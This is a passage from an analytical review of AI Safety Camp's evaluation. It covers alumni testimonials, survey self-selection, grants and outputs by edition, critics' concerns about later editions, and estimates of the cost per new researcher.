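Holton and Yagudin name two of the people who called the camp pivotal, Gavin Leech and Lucius Bushnaq. Both have described publicly what it did for them.

In a comment on Arb Research's report, Leech wrote that the main benefit of the 2018 camp was a "hero licence", meaning encouragement from others and less uncertainty about whether to try. Leech guessed that perhaps a quarter of participants had needed this, and that it works 20 times better in person. Leech also suggested giving the camp less credit for participants who needed it, because independence and conviction are so valuable in research. Excluding Leech because of the connection to Arb reduces the number who called the camp pivotal to three or four out of 23, or 13 to 17% (own calculation).

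Bushnaq, whom the evaluators considered the most impactful of the five, credits AISC 6 with the start of a career in AI safety. In a comment on Ellen and Linsefors's appeal, Bushnaq said that MATS could not have replaced the camp. Bushnaq gave the camp €5,000 and later donated again. The donations are stronger evidence of sincerity than a survey rating, though the camp suited Bushnaq unusually well.

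Leech went to a ten-day retreat, and Bushnaq joined an edition in which mentors picked the topics, so neither account describes the camp as it now runs.

### Who answers alumni surveys

Self-selection affects any survey of this kind, but it can distort the results more when few people reply. About 10% of camp participants replied to Arb, compared with 46% of the alumni MATS contacted in 2024. The two surveys found similar shares of people active in AI safety, at 71% for the camp and 78% for MATS. One would expect a larger gap because MATS is far more selective. The gap may be small partly because Arb's question included side projects, and partly because people who had left the field didn't reply.

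An analysis of the 123 responses to a 2025 MATS alumni survey warned that the sample was heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and recommended treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. Arb's survey has the same problem, so its results are also best read as an upper bound.

When a critic objected that the organisers had paid for Arb's evaluation, Linsefors pointed to two earlier assessments they had not commissioned. For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), an independent alignment researcher interviewed a sample of participants and mentors, and thought the camp was "really cool" but that what it was good for depended on many details. The other was a survey about resources for people working on alignment. The organisers say the camp had the highest average usefulness rating in that survey. Both assessments came out before the camp switched to research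 leads.

### No results by edition

The evaluation gives no separate results for any edition. The survey had 24 respondents across eight editions, an average of three per edition, which is too few to compare. The tracking combines AISC 4, 5 and 6 into one group of 101, and Holton and Yagudin don't say which editions the eight new researchers came from.

In their December 2023 appeal, the organisers said the evaluation would compare the online camps with the in-person ones, and that the result would help them decide whether to bring back in-person camps. The published report does not include this comparison. Linsefors had promised a second report, which was also meant to include interviews with the camp's most successful alumni, but Arb does not appear to have published it.

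Jan Kulveit, a researcher who had worked with an AISC 2 team, thought the basic problem with the evaluation was that the camps had differed too much in format, structure, leadership and participants for anyone to evaluate them as one thing. Holton replied that these differences were why the tracking of AISC 4 to 6 deserved more trust than the survey. Leech added that the report could have stressed more that the main estimates probably don't generalise beyond the online camps.

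### Grants and outputs by edition

Two of the organisers' lists allow a rough comparison of editions. One, in Ellen's appeal for the 11th edition, gives the grants that teams received after each camp. The other records papers, posts and software. The table shows totals from both lists (own count). The output totals exclude a duplicate and five entries for work not yet released. They also count under AISC 5 two entries by one of its teams that the organisers appear to have filed under later editions by mistake.

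| Edition | Format | Follow-up grants | Outputs | Of which papers or drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC 1 (2018) | In person | $30,000 | 3 | 1 |
| AISC 2 (2018) | In person | None listed | 9 | 2 |
| AISC 3 (2019) | In person | $240,000 | 4 | 1 |
| AISC 4 (2020) | Online | $5,000 | 5 | 0 |
| AISC 5 (2021) | Online | $49,000 | 10 | 2 |
| AISC 6 (2022) | Online | $135,000 | 16 | 1 |
| AISC 7 (2022) | In person, by invitation | $305,000 | 1 | 0 |
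| AISC 8 (2023) | Online, research leads | $594,000 | 14 | 2 |
| AISC 9 (2024) | Online, research leads | $20,000 | 16 | 5 |

The grants are a poor measure of an edition's quality, because each large total depends on one team. One project received all the money listed for AISC 3, and another received all of it for AISC 8. The AISC 7 money went to the project Ellen leads. Teams from AISC 9 also had less than a year to raise funds before the organisers drew up the list.

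The outputs are slightly more useful, because more teams contributed to them. Ellen had accepted that a fall in papers relative to the size of the camp would be a bad sign, but the rate stayed at about three per 100 people. AISC 4 to 6 produced three papers, and Arb tracked 101 people from those editions, while AISC 9 produced five papers with 159 participants. Total outputs fell from 31 per 100 people to 10, or to 13 if you include work that AISC 9 teams had yet to release, because the number of posts and software projects did not keep pace with the camp's growth.

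I would not read much into the fall, though.

The list counts a single post and a long series of posts as one entry each, and earlier teams had more time to add to it.

### Did the later camps get worse?

The organisers and their critics disagree about which editions were weak. Ellen ranked AISC 3 and AISC 4 lowest. Ellen was burned out during AISC 3, the pandemic suddenly forced AISC 4 online, and both editions had very little money. Yet AISC 3 led to one of the larger sets of grants, and JJ Hepburn, who attended it, called the camp one of the most pivotal moments of their career. Chris Leong said they got "immense value" from the 2020 edition.

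Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the LTFF, was more worried about the later editions. In a comment that Ellen linked to under the January 2024 appeal, Habryka described reviewing the research leads and teams for an upcoming camp, probably the 2023 one. Habryka found almost none of the research directions or leads exciting and thought the leads were much worse than in past years. Habryka considered funding only the few promising teams but recommended against a grant. Habryka still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but did not think their record was a good guide to the new format, and suggested that Arb's report had treated it as one.

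Habryka judged the plans before the teams had done the work, but the judgement is still relevant because a weak lead could affect everyone on the team. Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion, and that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of what others in the field do. The organisers accept any project that meets a minimum standard, so Linsefors expected critics to dislike many projects and to disagree about which ones.

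Thomas Kwa, who had also criticised the camp's publication record, argued that MATS had become more prestigious and that the camp should no longer expect to attract the best people. Linsefors agreed that the average level was lower than at MATS but said this was deliberate. Linsefors argued that no selective programme picks perfectly, and that the camp gives a chance to people the others miss, some of whom later get into MATS.

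Several alumni defended the newer camps. Bushnaq had looked briefly at the AISC 9 projects and was surprised to find them no worse on average than those in AISC 6, even though established mentors had not proposed them. Tristan Williams, a research lead in AISC 9, reported that two team members had gone from being interested in AI safety to focusing on it, and that at least one of them gave the project much of the credit. Leong returned to lead a project in a later edition and found that even more valuable than taking part in 2020, but wanted the organisers to filter projects more strictly because newcomers could not be expected to judge which directions were worth pursuing. Linsefors answered that every project already needs a plausible account of how it would help.

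These accounts show that the research-lead format has worked for some people, but not how often it works. Most come from donors or supporters writing on a fundraising page.

Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021 and found the camp somewhat useful, was concerned about advocacy at AISC 9. Three of the four projects in Ellen's area, which aimed to restrict AI development, seemed to Barnett to be about communication, politics or advocacy. Barnett feared that poor advocacy could make people in AI safety look careless, and that newcomers might not realise how unusual some of the views behind it were. Ellen replied that each project had a carefully limited scope. Barnett still thought the camp was probably good overall, but the concern is relevant to Arb's assumption that the camp does no harm to the field. The editions that Arb tracked did not have advocacy projects organised in this way.

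### Applying the old rate to larger camps

Holton's estimate of 5 to 10% was for future camps, but the evidence came mainly from AISC 4 to 6. The evaluators reported that the number of team members grew from 32 in AISC 4 to 130 in AISC 9.

The camp also became less selective. AISC 6 received 229 team applications in 2022, and fewer than 67 people joined, under 30% of those who applied. AISC 9 received 222 in 2024, and 130 people joined its teams, nearly 60% of applicants (own calculation from the organisers' figures).

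The effect of this on the conversion rate is unclear. People who would not have got into an earlier edition may be less likely to become researchers, but those who do may have had fewer other ways into the field, so more of their success would be due to the camp. However, newcomers in 2024 had more training programmes to choose from than those in 2020, and some would have found another route without the camp.

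The results depend heavily on this assumption. At 5 to 10%, a camp with 130 team members would produce about 7 to 13 new researchers. But it may be that only a few people per edition are ever likely to change course, however many the camp admits. The tracking found eight such people in three editions, just under three per edition, which would be about 2% of 130. If that number stayed fixed, each new researcher would cost roughly $22,000 to $112,000 with the budgets Holton and Yagudin used, instead of their $6,000 to $60,000 (own calculation). This is a pessimistic case, but it is consistent with the tracking data.

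Holton suggested repeating the analysis on AISC 8, which was large enough to study as a single group with one format and one level of selection. Its participants have now had about three and a half years to publish or find jobs, roughly twice as long as AISC 6 participants had when Arb reported.
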